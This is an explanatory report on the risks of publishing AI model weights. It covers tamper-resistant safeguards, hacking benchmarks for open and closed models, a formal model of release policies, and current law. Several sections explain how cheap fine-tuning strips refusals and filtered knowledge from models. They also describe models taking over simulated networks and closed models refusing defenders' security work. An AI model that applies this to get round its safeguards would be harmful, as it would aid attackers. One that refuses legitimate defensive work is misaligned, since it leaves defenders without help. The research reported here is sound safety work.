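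An open model may not add more risk in biology than in cybersecurity today. A model can carry out a software attack itself, since the whole attack can happen on computers. A biological attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and in Hong and colleagues' trial most novices failed with or without AI. An open model will probably make cyberattacks more common first, while biological attacks remain rare but could kill far more people. A small increase in probability can therefore matter more in biology than a large one in cybersecurity. For example, a one-in-10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills ten million people amounts to 1,000 expected deaths a year.

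Biological defenders can also use practical barriers that don't depend on the model. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders and check customers' identities. Better ventilation and stocks of good masks would reduce the spread of many airborne diseases, including unidentified ones. Kapoor and colleagues cite the argument that measures like these, which act after someone has obtained the information, may be more effective than restricting it. They would also protect people against misuse of closed models and natural epidemics, but they take years to put in place, while a developer can publish a model in an afternoon.

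## Which safeguards still work once the weights are public?

Amodei and the signatories of the July letter already agree about models that lack dangerous abilities, so much of the dispute over open weights would disappear if developers could permanently keep those abilities out of a model. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can't achieve this, because a short, cheap round of fine-tuning removes the refusals.

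*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), by Stephen Casper and co-authors, considers only safeguards that users can't trivially disable. That excludes filters on a model's output and leaves mainly methods that change what the weights contain. Even these methods have to hold against the most capable person willing to break them and share the result because, as Tse and colleagues point out, one person who strips the safeguards from a model can pass the altered copy to everyone else.

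### Suppressing knowledge after training

The most convenient approach would be to train a model normally and then suppress its dangerous knowledge. Circuit breaking, a leading method, trains small corrections that scramble the model's internal activity on dangerous topics but not on harmless ones. Latent adversarial training goes further by disturbing the internal activity to bring out the unwanted behaviour and training the model to withstand these disturbances.

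In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested both methods on models with 6.9 billion weights. The researchers came from Britain's AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes open models. Both methods worked well while the weights were unchanged, but further training on encyclopedia text unrelated to dangerous biology quickly undid them. A law firm that fine-tuned such a model on its own contracts could therefore remove the protection by accident.

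Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard in a model's weights survives later changes to them. O'Brien and colleagues report that earlier methods consistently failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, each a small update to the weights. These methods probably failed because they hid the knowledge they targeted without removing it from the model.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Training-data filtering removes documents about a dangerous topic before training starts, so the model has no knowledge of it to suppress later. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with biology. They tested the models on related and fairly harmless facts, such as which viruses are good at carrying genes into cells, rather than on real weapons instructions.

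The filter had two stages. The first used a list of telltale terms that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents. The filter kept any training document with fewer than two of these terms, which was more than 90% of them. A small classifier could then check the rest and keep the harmless ones. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and deleted every flagged document, which removed 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in the final stage. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

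The researchers then trained models from scratch, with and without the filter. On a version of the biology test that did not let models compare the possible answers, the filtered models scored about as well as random guessing. They did not do noticeably worse than the unfiltered models on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the material that had been removed from their training data. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, more than ten times what protections added after training could withstand. This is the best result so far for a safeguard that has to work after the weights are public.

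The attack took 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost only about $100 at $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can manage 100 training steps can probably manage thousands more. They think the main obstacle would be getting good training data. They used an existing dataset, which had cost other researchers over $200,000 to create along with its accompanying tests. A dataset of truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. That might stop a lone criminal, but it wouldn't stop a government, and nobody knows how much material an attacker would need.

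The models were also weak by current standards. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights, and a model that large might infer some of the missing facts from the general biology it had learned.

The researchers also tried adding false information about dangerous biology to the training data. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. They suspect that even false biology helped the models guess the answers.

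### When the user supplies the facts

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. When they included the relevant summary with the question, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

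O'Brien and colleagues argue that a person who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model adds little. That is convincing for a single fact in a summary, but less so for a novice with fifty papers who can't tell which ones matter or how their methods fit together. An AI agent with a search tool could also find the papers itself. Filtering training data therefore protects best when the information is hard to find in public.

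### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried filtering on a commercial model in October 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more post-training, the later stages that build on a model's basic training. During this post-training, the model got steadily better at exploiting security flaws. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. The company removed both and kept ordinary programming tasks.

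To measure the effect, Moonshot tested the model on programs such as the Linux kernel. It gave the model each program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. The model had three attempts to make the program run an attacker's code. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

| Model | Tasks solved |
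|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3.

One explanation is that hacking overlaps with ordinary programming. A model that can follow how a program handles its input, notice a mistake and keep testing until something works has most of what it needs to write an exploit. Deleting texts about attacks from the training data removes some specialist knowledge but leaves those skills.

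The timing of the filtering may also matter. K3.1 Pro started from K3, which had already learned from whatever security material was in its original data, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning. Moonshot would have to train a new model from scratch to find out how much earlier filtering would help, so its figures don't prove that filtering must fail for hacking.

Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, published on 8 December, suggest that the released model is still highly capable at hacking. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the first open-weight model to reach that level on the institute's new simulated networks. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that K3.1 Pro took over a small corporate network in three of ten attempts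 and Mythos 5 in two of ten, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each successful attack by K3.1 Pro cost about $42. The model refused no requests, and the testers did not have to modify it. As in the institute's test of K3, the networks had no active defenders.

According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), Moonshot aimed only to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot seems to have succeeded, since two of OpenAI's closed models completed the institute's hardest network and K3.1 Pro did not. But Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5, so an unrestricted model that matches it can add a lot of danger without extending the frontier.

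### Modules that a developer can delete

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train a model on dangerous subjects so that its knowledge of them can later be removed. Most of the researchers work at the company AE Studio, and two are at Anthropic. Each layer of their model has a large core and several small modules, one for each sensitive subject.

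When the training data is about virology, the core and the virology module work together. Training always updates the module but updates the core only half the time, so most of the specialist knowledge ends up in the module. When the data is ordinary text, training updates the core, sometimes with a random module switched on, so that the core learns to work with or without it. Before publishing the weights, the developer can delete any module it considers too dangerous. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes an earlier, stricter method in which text on the unwanted subject never updates the shared weights.

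The main advantage over filtering is cost, because a developer who wants five versions of a model with different abilities can train one modular model instead of five filtered ones. Roland and colleagues tested the method with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a specialised codebase. Deleting a module worked about as well as never training on its subject.

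Modular training also copes better with documents that nobody has labelled. To measure how much a model still knew about a removed subject, the researchers asked how far an ordinary model had got in its training when it could predict text on that subject equally well:

score = training the ordinary model needed to predict the text this well ÷ training it needed to reach its final level

When only half the training data had labels, modular training scored 0.60 and filtering scored 0.85, where a lower score means more complete removal. Filtering trains the whole model on any unlabelled virology papers, whereas in modular training, a module that already specialises in virology seems to absorb much of their content. This could matter a great deal, because no developer can label trillions of tokens perfectly.

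Much of the 0.60 score on the removed subject probably reflects general language skills, which help with text on any subject, rather than remaining knowledge of it. Encouragingly, removal also became more complete as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, although K3 is 560 times larger than the biggest of them.

Amodei mentioned this research in Anthropic's July statement as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. The evidence so far doesn't support a stronger claim. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the deleted knowledge with only about half a million tokens, roughly a six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues also don't know how the method interacts with post-training, the stage in which K3.1 Pro learned so much about hacking.

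The cybersecurity result is especially weak evidence about attacks. The module learned from research papers, while the core learned from a large collection of ordinary code. Deleting the module made the model worse at predicting security papers, but nobody tested whether it could still write an exploit. Roland and colleagues accept that perhaps no method can separate abilities that overlap heavily.

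### Who loses the missing abilities

A developer that removes an ability from an open model removes it for every user, not just criminals. Moonshot argues that open models help people check old software that rarely gets a security review, and those people would lose that help if Moonshot removed hacking skills completely. A thoroughly filtered model might have been as little help to Hugging Face in dealing with the intrusion into its systems as the closed models that refused.

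In biology, the loss of knowledge would mostly affect specialists. O'Brien and colleagues checked that their models kept other knowledge, but left virology and medical genomics out of those checks because the subjects overlapped too much with what they wanted to remove. So their finding of no noticeable loss doesn't cover the researchers most likely to notice one. A vaccine laboratory could make up for some of the loss by giving the model its own collection of papers, using the same weakness that helps an attacker.

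Modules offer another compromise. A developer could publish the core model without, for example, its virology module, and let approved laboratories use the complete model on the developer's servers. Sending them the module would be riskier, because a single leaked copy would let anyone restore the ability. Laboratories using the servers would have to send their data to the developer, but the dispute over access would at least concern a few abilities instead of the whole model.

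### Why biology is a better candidate than hacking

Dangerous biology depends on precise facts that appear in a small share of training documents, and removing the facts about viruses would inconvenience some scientists. Hacking depends much more on general programming skill, which many customers want from a model, so removing everything that contributes to hacking would ruin the product.

A model can also relearn hacking more easily than biology. A computer can check within moments whether an exploit works, so an attacker with enough chips could set a model thousands of practice tasks and reward its successes automatically. Checking an answer in biology requires an experiment or reliable data. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which rules out most small gangs, at least until a better-equipped group shares its version.

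Filtering training data seems to work poorly against bad behaviour that needs no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues report that models trained without toxic text are not consistently harder to turn toxic, and they suspect that filtering works only for precise knowledge.

These methods work better for biology than for hacking, which is fortunate because defence is also slower in biology. A developer could reasonably filter biology data strictly, even if that makes the model less useful to virologists, and rely more on quick software fixes to limit the harm from hacking.

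Such a filter should be tested on a model as large as K3 before anyone relies on it. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several leading developers said they filtered harmful material, but none said precisely what they had removed or how well it had worked. Moonshot has since published a comparison of results with and without hacking material removed. The same comparison for biology would be more useful, especially if outside experts first spent a few months and a realistic budget trying to teach the model the removed material.

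## Whom does keeping a model closed hold back?

Nobody has yet found a way to remove hacking skills from a model without making it worse at programming, but a developer worried about hackers can still keep the weights private. Keeping them private does little to stop an attacker who can get a comparable model elsewhere, and it may greatly hinder a small security team that has no other source. The value of keeping a model closed therefore depends on how soon a substitute appears and who can use it first.

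### How far behind are open models?

Britain's AI Security Institute has tracked the hacking abilities of leading models since 2023. In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models take 4 to 7 months to match closed ones at hacking. The lag was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

The institute tested two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 separate tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws, with five attempts at each. Eighteen tasks suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight required an expert with at least ten years in the field. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, and V4-Pro matched the five-month-old Opus 4.5. The institute also ran both open models on The Last Ones, the simulated company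 network it later used to test K3. GLM-5.2 got as far in that network as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, while V4-Pro fell short of the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The open models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, one long attempt at the network cost roughly $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, though each would probably not get as far.

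The evidence for the lag is stronger than the evidence that it is shrinking. AISI tested only two models, treats its few simulated networks as weaker evidence than the 70 tasks, and did not try to maximize the open models' performance. The 2025 figure comes from internal tests, and AISI has not published the results for each model.

A model can be strong overall but weak at hacking. K3 tied with GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's text ranking, but UK AISI and CAISI found that it reached step 17 of 32 on average in a hacking test called The Last Ones, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On an exploit-writing test, K3 scored 32.2% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The testers had switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure their full ability.

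The Decoder suggests that distillation might explain K3's weakness. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would give a model trained on them few examples of hacking. If so, the classifiers slowed attackers both by blocking their requests and by keeping those examples out of a rival's training data. But this is a guess, and Moonshot denies copying Fable.

The newest general measurement is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka. For each open model, he counts the days between the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or better score on a combined index and the day the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, came out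 on 1 December and was 175 days behind.

Other groups got somewhat longer general lags. The research group Epoch AI put the average since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla estimated 4.4 months from the length of the tasks models can complete. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the open model roughly level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that could not have leaked into its training data. Public tests may therefore understate the lag.

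Two later measurements of hacking ability gave results similar to the July study's. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch AI index, and the AI Security Institute wrote in December that the gap had "broadly held".

| Source | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Separate hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
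| Barry | Hacking, combined index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AI Security Institute | Attacks on simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | General, average for 2026 | Leading open models | 4 months |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |

The general lag has gone up and down. By Raschka's method, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

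These figures don't measure how long a particular attacker has to wait. A spy agency might steal a closed model's weights months before an open model matches it. But Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run K3, so a small gang or hospital may have the model's weights and be unable to run them. Closed developers may also have had their models for some time before releasing them.

### A model of who waits

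Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a mathematical model of the problem. In it, a developer has already built a model that is useful for both attack and defence, and chooses one of four release policies:

- Controlled access, where the developer keeps the weights and decides who may use the model.
- A defender-first window, where selected defenders get the model early and the developer later publishes the weights with safeguards.
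- Immediate publication of the weights with safeguards.
- Immediate publication with minimal restrictions.

Three groups respond to the choice to keep a model closed. Skilled attackers, such as spy agencies or organised criminal groups, will look for a substitute if they can't get the model. Casual misusers mostly take whatever is easy to get. The third group is defenders, the many organisations and volunteer programmers who protect their own systems.

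Under controlled access in Commey's baseline, skilled attackers find an adequate substitute at a rate (λ_S) of 0.95 per year, and defenders at a rate (λ_D) of 0.70. The average wait is 1/λ years, or about 12.6 months for attackers and 17 for defenders. Both rates are illustrative assumptions.

To compare the two groups, the model adds up the time each spends with a substitute and gives less weight to time further in the future. Access at a moment t years from now has a weight of e^(−ρt), where ρ is the discount rate. With ρ at 0.35, access a year from now counts for about 70% as much as access today. Someone who finds a substitute after T years and keeps it has a total of:

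e^(−ρT) ÷ ρ

T is random, so the next step is to average over all possible waits. When the chance of success per day stays constant, the average of e^(−ρT) is λ ÷ (λ + ρ). The group's expected access is therefore:

A = λ ÷ (ρ(λ + ρ))

For attackers this is 0.95 ÷ (0.35 × 1.30), or about 2.09. For defenders it is 0.70 ÷ (0.35 × 1.05), or about 1.90. The formula therefore gives attackers a slight advantage under controlled access, and it gives them some advantage whenever λ_S is greater than λ_D, whatever the discount rate.

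Attackers wouldn't necessarily prefer the model to stay closed, because they also gain from publication, though less than defenders do. With immediate publication, both groups would have 1 ÷ 0.35, or about 2.86, which is a gain of 0.77 for attackers and 0.95 for defenders.

The result also leaves out casual misusers, who have few ways to find a substitute. If a group finds substitutes at a yearly rate λ, the chance that it still has none after one year of controlled access is e^(−λ). That is 39% for skilled attackers and 50% for defenders, but close to 100% for casual misusers, whose rate is near zero. Publishing the model would therefore help casual misusers most. Each may do less damage than a skilled attacker, but there could be many of them.

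The model's usefulness for attack and defence also matters. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful to attackers as to defenders, so publishing it adds slightly more to attackers' abilities than to defenders'.

Skilled attackers might be faster because they can steal weights, open accounts under false names or buy access from a middleman, while a town council has to follow the law and its own purchasing rules. But much of the substitution in 2026 came from published weights, which reach everyone on the same day. Commey's model can't represent this because it treats the two groups' waits as independent. When the substitute is an open model, a group can gain an advantage only by putting it to use faster. In a version of Commey's model that includes delays in putting the AI model to use, immediate publication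 with safeguards beat the defender-first window only when defenders had shorter delays than skilled attackers.

### How much of a head start do defenders need?

A defender-first window helps only if defenders have put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. If defenders finish at a rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the chance of this is:

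μ ÷ (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

The first part is the chance that defenders beat attackers if the window never closes. The second part accounts for the deadline. Commey sets μ at 2.5, so defenders need almost five months on average. With λ_S at 0.95, defenders have about a 9% chance of success in a two-week window and about 60% in a six-month window. Even if the window never closed, their chance would be only 72%, because attackers sometimes find a substitute first.

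These results depend heavily on how fast the defenders work. Browser programmers who need two weeks on average would have a 62% chance of finishing within a two-week window. At the other extreme, Commey considers defenders who need two years on average, against attackers who need three months. A one-year window then succeeds about 11% of the time, and a longer one hardly helps.

The formula covers a single typical deployment. If the developer gives early access to large software companies but leaves out the volunteers who maintain a widely used program, the companies may finish on time while everyone who relies on that program stays exposed. The early-access window could also fail if one of the selected defenders leaked the model, but the formula does not include that risk.

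### Which policy comes out best?

Commey ranks the four policies by adding up the benefits of access, then subtracting the harm from attacks and casual misuse and a further penalty for irreversible losses. With the baseline numbers, a defender-first window narrowly beats immediate publication with safeguards. Controlled access is third and minimally restricted publication is last. The best window lasts 1.72 years, but the model caps the window at two years, and Commey warns against reading the 1.72-year figure as a recommendation.

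The baseline numbers are only assumptions, so Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs, including the speed of each group and the amount of casual misuse. The table shows how often each policy came out best with the standard input ranges and with wider ones.

| Policy | Standard ranges | Wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
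| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights, minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The 43.6% in the first row is the share of combinations in which publishing with safeguards won, not the probability that developers should do it. The combinations are spread evenly across ranges that Commey chose, and nobody knows whether real conditions are equally likely to fall anywhere in them. Widening the ranges raised the share for controlled access from 7.7% to 32.3% without any new evidence about attackers or defenders.

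The amount of casual misuse affected the results much more than the speed of skilled attackers did. Controlled access won 2.5% of the time where there was least casual misuse and 38.2% where there was most. It won 25.3% of the time in the quarter of combinations where skilled attackers were slowest relative to defenders, and 12.9% in the quarter where they were fastest. People who argue that determined attackers will get a model anyway are therefore leaving out casual misusers, who matter more in these results.

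Two of the model's assumptions favour publishing weights. The first is that open weights bring larger benefits than controlled access, except at one end of the widest ranges, where the benefits are equal. Commey calls this ordering the most consequential structural assumption. The second is that safeguards on published weights deter some casual misuse. The baseline figure is 62%, and it is never below 30% in the standard ranges.

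That second assumption looks optimistic for current open models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of ten exploit-writing tasks with no stated malicious purpose. One person can also remove a model's safeguards and share the altered copy, which a casual misuser then only has to find. Releasing some models with nominal safeguards may therefore be closer to minimally restricted publication, the policy that wins least often.

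### Nineteen days without Fable

In June 2026, the US government unintentionally ran something close to a real test of the argument from substitutes. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered it to block foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that officials feared people could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not practically sort the users of a shared cloud service by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

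Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the next day. The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* reports that Z.ai cited the order as evidence that customers couldn't rely on American models, and that its shares rose 33%. Z.ai published the model's weights on 16 June.

Two weeks into the shutdown, the Commerce Department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". The department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, and access began to return the next day, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The commitments included steps to limit the abuse of Fable's hacking abilities, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

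GLM-5.2 was not a real substitute for Mythos 5. CAISI placed GLM-5.2's hacking ability near that of Opus 4.6, which had come out in February. CAISI did not test Mythos 5, but it did test the earlier Mythos Preview. The table gives percentage scores from four of CAISI's tests, with the external safeguards on the American models switched off.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
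|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing exploits | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| PhD-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

As a replacement, GLM-5.2 was adequate for help with science questions but poor for someone who wanted the best available help with exploits. Anthropic argued during the shutdown that the ability that prompted the order was widely available, citing GPT-5.5, a closed model. Judging by the scores, GPT-5.5 looks like a much better replacement for exploit work than GLM-5.2, though its public version had safeguards that the tested version lacked.

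Fable 5 was a different case because its classifiers passed hacking requests to Opus 4.8, which the order did not name. Among foreign attackers, only those who could get past the classifiers lost access to Fable's full hacking ability, and the order might have delayed them by nineteen days. Everyone else who used the two models lost them too, including people who defend networks. The Next Web reports that about 100 cybersecurity leaders, including Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, asked the government to reverse an order that had "taken the best models away from defenders".

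Nobody can work out a substitution rate from this episode. Z.ai could not have trained GLM-5.2 in a day, so it was already developing the model when the order came. The release shows only that capable open models now come out often enough for one to appear during a three-week ban.

Hugging Face's investigation of its intrusion in July is better evidence that a weaker model can be good enough. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 for the work, which covered more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. In Commey's terms, the model was an adequate substitute in reconstructing an attack, even though it was not a substitute for Mythos 5 overall. The company recommended that closed developers keep their safeguards, and that defenders have a tested model of their own ready for work that hosted models refuse.

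The Next Web also pointed out that Anthropic argued in June, much as the July letter did in defending open weights, that restricting one capable model doesn't remove the ability from the world but does hurt people who follow the rules. The article gives Anthropic's best reply, that selling access to a model you still control is different from publishing one that anyone can copy and change. The comparison is convincing when applied to skilled attackers who already have a good substitute. It is much less convincing for casual misusers, who would have to get past Fable's classifiers but could run a published model without classifiers.

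### What a few months can buy

The argument from substitutes is strongest against a permanent ban, since most abilities will be public before long. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed ones in 2027. But a delay can be useful even if everyone knows it will end.

Suppose that attackers can get a new hacking ability only from an open model, and that selected defenders have the closed one from the start. At the repair speed Commey assumes, a defender has about a 57% chance of finishing repairs in time if the open model lags by four months, and 77% if it lags by seven. A few months of restraint therefore gives defenders good odds. Those odds fall as the lag shrinks, but faster repairs could make up for it. A defender who took two months on average would have an 86% chance of finishing within four.

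This depends on defenders having the closed model and using it. During the June shutdown, part of the lag passed while most of them had no access. Project Glasswing used the time better by searching for flaws with Mythos Preview. But Commey notes that nobody has measured how long defenders take to turn access into working protection, so developers' claims about head starts are hard to check.

The other reason to wait is to hold back casual misusers. They won't steal weights or train a copy, so a closed model with decent safeguards may stop them until somebody publishes an equivalent, and Anthropic can't choose when that happens. Anthropic limited access to Mythos 5 in June, which kept that model's level of hacking ability away from casual misusers for about five months, until Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights.

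Publishing a very large model may not give casual misusers direct access to it, because few of them own the chips to run it. Most would have to rent it from a hosting company, which can check requests and close accounts. This protection is weaker than a closed developer's, because a misuser can look for a less careful host, and it disappears once a smaller model can do the same job.

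## How do current laws treat open and closed models?

Developers have mostly decided for themselves when to release a model and whether to publish its weights. Governments now have some say, but their approaches differ widely. The European Union places the same safety duties on the most powerful models whether they are open or closed. The White House reviews only closed ones. China has drafted a licensing system for AI exports that could cover new open-weight models but would not cover hosted access.

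Lawmakers writing any such rule need a trigger, the fact that brings a duty into force. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is easy to estimate before release but only roughly related to danger. Measured capability is closer to what people worry about, but to measure it, regulators need good tests and someone to run them. Lawmakers can also use a model's country of origin or how it is released.

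| Rules | Trigger | Effect of publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | Offering a general-purpose model in the EU (as a guide, one trained with over 10^23 operations) | A free and open-source licence removes the documentation duties |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | More than 10^25 operations, or a European Commission decision based on capability or impact | None |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | None |
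| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California's | None |
| White House review, voluntary | High capability and closed weights, according to press reports | The review does not apply |
| US export controls | Sending controlled technology abroad or releasing it to a foreign national | Published software is generally exempt |
| China's rules on generative AI services | Offering a service to the public in mainland China | The duties fall on whoever runs the service |
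| China's draft export controls | Sending any of 23 listed AI technologies abroad | Simpler licensing, and an exemption for technology already public |

None of these rules bans a model because of where it comes from. The Trump administration considered banning Chinese open models in July 2026, but officials told CNN in August that it was not preparing a ban. Origin still matters for export controls, since a government can only restrict what leaves its country or depends on its technology.

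### The European exemption and where it ends

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. A company that offers one in Europe must write technical documentation for regulators and a separate set for businesses that build on the model. It also needs a policy for complying with copyright law, a public summary of its training data and, if it is based outside the EU, a representative there. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts both downloads and access through a programming interface as ways of putting a model on the market.

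Open-source models are exempt from both sets of documentation and from the need for a representative. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model, according to the European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the Act's text as of July 2026. Under the Commission's guidelines, the developer also may not charge for any of this.

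The licence can require credit to the developer, or require that altered versions carry the same terms, as Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* explains. But the guidelines rule out licences that are limited to research or that require special permission above a certain number of users. Llama 2 would therefore not qualify for the exemption, because its licence has such a clause, set at 700 million monthly users. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

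The EU's test is easier to pass than the Open Source Initiative's because it does not require the training code or a detailed account of the data. The Act partly makes up for this by still requiring a copyright policy and a training-data summary for every open model. *Recital 104* explains that an open release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the data behind a model.

The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks from the most advanced models that could significantly affect the EU. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model is capable enough to fall into this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must tell the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. It must then test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious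 incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can argue that its model is less capable than the threshold implies, but if the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from the day the model crossed the threshold.

### Is 10^25 the right number?

A common estimate of training compute is:

operations = 6 × weights used for each token × tokens in the training data

Training a model the size of the larger Olmo 3, with 32 billion weights, on 6 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, well below the threshold. Many of the largest models use only a small part of their weights for each token. A model with a trillion weights that used 40 billion per token and trained on 25 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is also below the threshold.

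The threshold can also catch too many models. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update. In May the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* said the threshold was under review, but the Act's text still contained the old number at the end of July.

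Raising the compute threshold to 10^26 would match the American state laws and restore the exemption for open-source models that fall between the old and new thresholds. That would help smaller developers, but it would not fix the main weakness of compute as a trigger, which is that it can miss changes in what a model can do. GLM-5.3, for example, was much better at hacking than its predecessor, although both had the same base model. A regulator who looked only at the size of the training run could easily have missed the change.

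The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. This power is more useful than a better threshold would be, provided the Commission has people who can run the tests. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the evaluation unit. Tens of models are above the threshold, so the unit has perhaps one person for each.

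### Europe starts to enforce the rules

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus, to which the Council gave final approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amendment mostly concerns other parts of the Act and left the open-source exemption and the compute threshold unchanged. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, partly because the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026).

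Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models itself, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The first known inquiries concern closed models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU and what they had changed afterwards. The newsletter comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules. It also describes an open letter whose signatories complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. That complaint applies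 to open models too, but outsiders can repeat some of the tests on published weights.

### Washington leaves open models out

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 left the choice between open and closed release to developers but said that the government should create a supportive environment for open models. It described open models as valuable for startups that don't want to depend on a closed developer, for businesses with sensitive data and for academic research.

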